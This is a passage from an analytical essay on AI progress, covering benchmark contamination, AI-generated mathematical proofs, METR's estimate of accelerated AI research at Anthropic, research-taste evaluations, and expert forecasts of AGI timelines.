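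The model fully solved only about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. People had already chosen those problems and stated them exactly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) he expects useful applications to follow if mathematicians come to understand the new ideas. Understanding them is a different task from proving the theorems.

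### Do benchmarks mislead?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that high benchmark scores are poor evidence of general intelligence because the benchmarks are compromised. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public software projects. Leading models scored close to 80% on it, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's evaluators had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve reliably, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

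Remembered solutions inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. The 59.4% applies only to problems that the model had trouble with, so it isn't the share of the whole benchmark that was faulty.

On SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code to limit contamination, leading models at first scored about 23%, compared with more than 70% for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the difference. They also cite a study in which some commercial models could guess a wrong option that researchers had hidden from a multiple-choice question, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. They add that on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and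 published only the best result.

Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, applies to AI benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Anyone who treats each saturated benchmark as a step towards AGI may therefore be measuring how quickly developers learn to pass tests.

Contamination can't explain the new proofs, however, because proofs that nobody had written can't have been in a model's training data. Faulty marking isn't a plausible explanation either, because 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but for the zeta result that statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

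The proofs may still rely heavily on known methods. The paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. But combining familiar ideas in new ways is what Marcus and Davis thought statistical pattern recognition couldn't do robustly. The proofs are also strong evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines won't cope with material that wasn't in their training.

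Like the ARC-AGI-3 games, mathematics has fixed rules, so Landgrebe and Smith can again reply that it isn't the kind of environment they mean. They also concede that bad benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible. Goodhart's law can apply to a whole field as well as to a single test. If developers concentrate on mathematics because it is easy to score, progress in mathematics will overstate progress in everything else, even if every proof is correct.

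### The pace at Anthropic

Progress in AI research matters more to forecasts than progress in mathematics, because better AI researchers could speed up everything else. From August to October 2026, staff of the evaluator METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether this speed-up had begun. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

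Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR based its published estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

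Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The index also shares the weaknesses of benchmarks. If Anthropic had started tuning its models more closely to the tests, the score would have risen faster without the same gain in useful ability.

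Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) why doubling progress would be a larger change than it sounds. Progress comes from more training computation and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half. If total progress doubles from 1 to 2 while computation still contributes 0.5, better methods must contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally and only the work increases, tripling the progress from better methods takes nine times as much work, because that progress grows with the square root of the work.

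Cotra's own range is four to nine times as much work. She raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about twelve. But the calculation is very sensitive to METR's result. If the acceleration were 1.4 instead of 2, better methods would have to contribute 0.9 instead of 0.5, and researchers would need only about three times as much work.

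Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in that time. This is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but the extrapolation also assumes that the benchmarks in the index represent what superintelligence would require.

### Choosing experiments and choosing questions

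AI research involves deciding what to try as well as writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this ability separately by giving models eight research problems, on topics such as selecting training data and adjusting trained models. Each model only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments on a single chip for up to 40 hours. At least two of 24 recruited human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the researchers used the best human attempt as the standard.

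The main measure is the computing time needed to reach a given score. A model that needs 20 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40 gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Since December 2025 the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

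The quality of the final results doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no such acceleration. The two measures can diverge because progress late in a run is slow. Suppose an expert's score rises from 0.95 after 10 hours to 1 after 40, and a model is always 0.05 ahead. The model reaches 1 after 10 hours, so its multiplier is 4, although its final score is only 5% higher than the expert's.

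Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' submissions for originality and found no structural component that was new to the literature, but they found none in the experts' submissions either. Most of the experts' submissions (72%) combined published components, which was also the most common approach in the models' more efficient runs. The experts were clearly better at judging results. The best of them first measured how much a score varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

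TasteVal supplies the research problem, so it can't show whether a model would choose a good one. Two other tests suggest that models are weaker at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and scored them by how often they agreed with experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for other researchers and the 50% expected by chance. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose marks, but nothing suggests that this explains the gap. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

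### Surveys and forecasts

In a survey of researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was only about scaling, so a respondent could have given that answer and still expected AGI within a few years.

The dates forecast in surveys have moved sharply earlier. The 2023 survey gave medians of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues report that these medians were 13 and 48 years later in a survey only a year before. The wording of a question can change the answer by 10 to 15 years, so neither date means much by itself, but a change of that size between successive surveys is informative. The 2023 survey came before the first reasoning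 models, and Sarma and colleagues knew of no newer survey on that scale in early 2026.

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of more specific forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and by Todd's count the companies passed that in July.

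These errors are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on benchmarks. Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI itself, and the errors are a weaker reason to move those forecasts earlier by the same proportion, because progress has been easiest on benchmarks. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than benchmark scores are, but a product can earn a lot while doing only part of a job.

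### 2030 or 2040?

Dwarkesh Patel had complained that AI systems don't learn on the job, and earlier in 2026 would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel revised that forecast on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. Patel now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

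Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. The ten-year gap overstates their disagreement, because automating all work takes more than matching experts in every field. A machine could equal the best surgeons and engineers years before there were enough robots to replace plumbers. But Erdil is much less confident that an explosion is close.

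Much depends on whether other fields resemble mathematics. AI development does in one respect, because researchers can train a model and measure the result. But a mathematician can test an idea by thinking, while an AI researcher often needs expensive computing time and a biologist may need months in a laboratory. Faster thinking helps less when experiments take most of the time, although TasteVal suggests that AI can also save time by choosing better experiments.

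Models' progress in mathematics shows that current methods need not stall at the level of the best humans when the work can be checked reliably. It also makes today's failures a poor guide to what models will be unable to do in a year, at least on tasks that developers can score. It doesn't show that models will improve as quickly at tasks without a score, or that they will learn lasting skills from experience.

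One of Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments bears on the first of these doubts. For four of their problems, they hid the scoring rule, so the models had to work out for themselves what a good result was. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The newer model was about eight times as efficient as the older one when the rule was visible and more than nine times as efficient when it was hidden. If these results held widely, ability on open-ended work would lag behind ability on checkable work but rise just as fast. Four problems are too few to establish that, and each still had a hidden numerical score, unlike a question such as what to study next.
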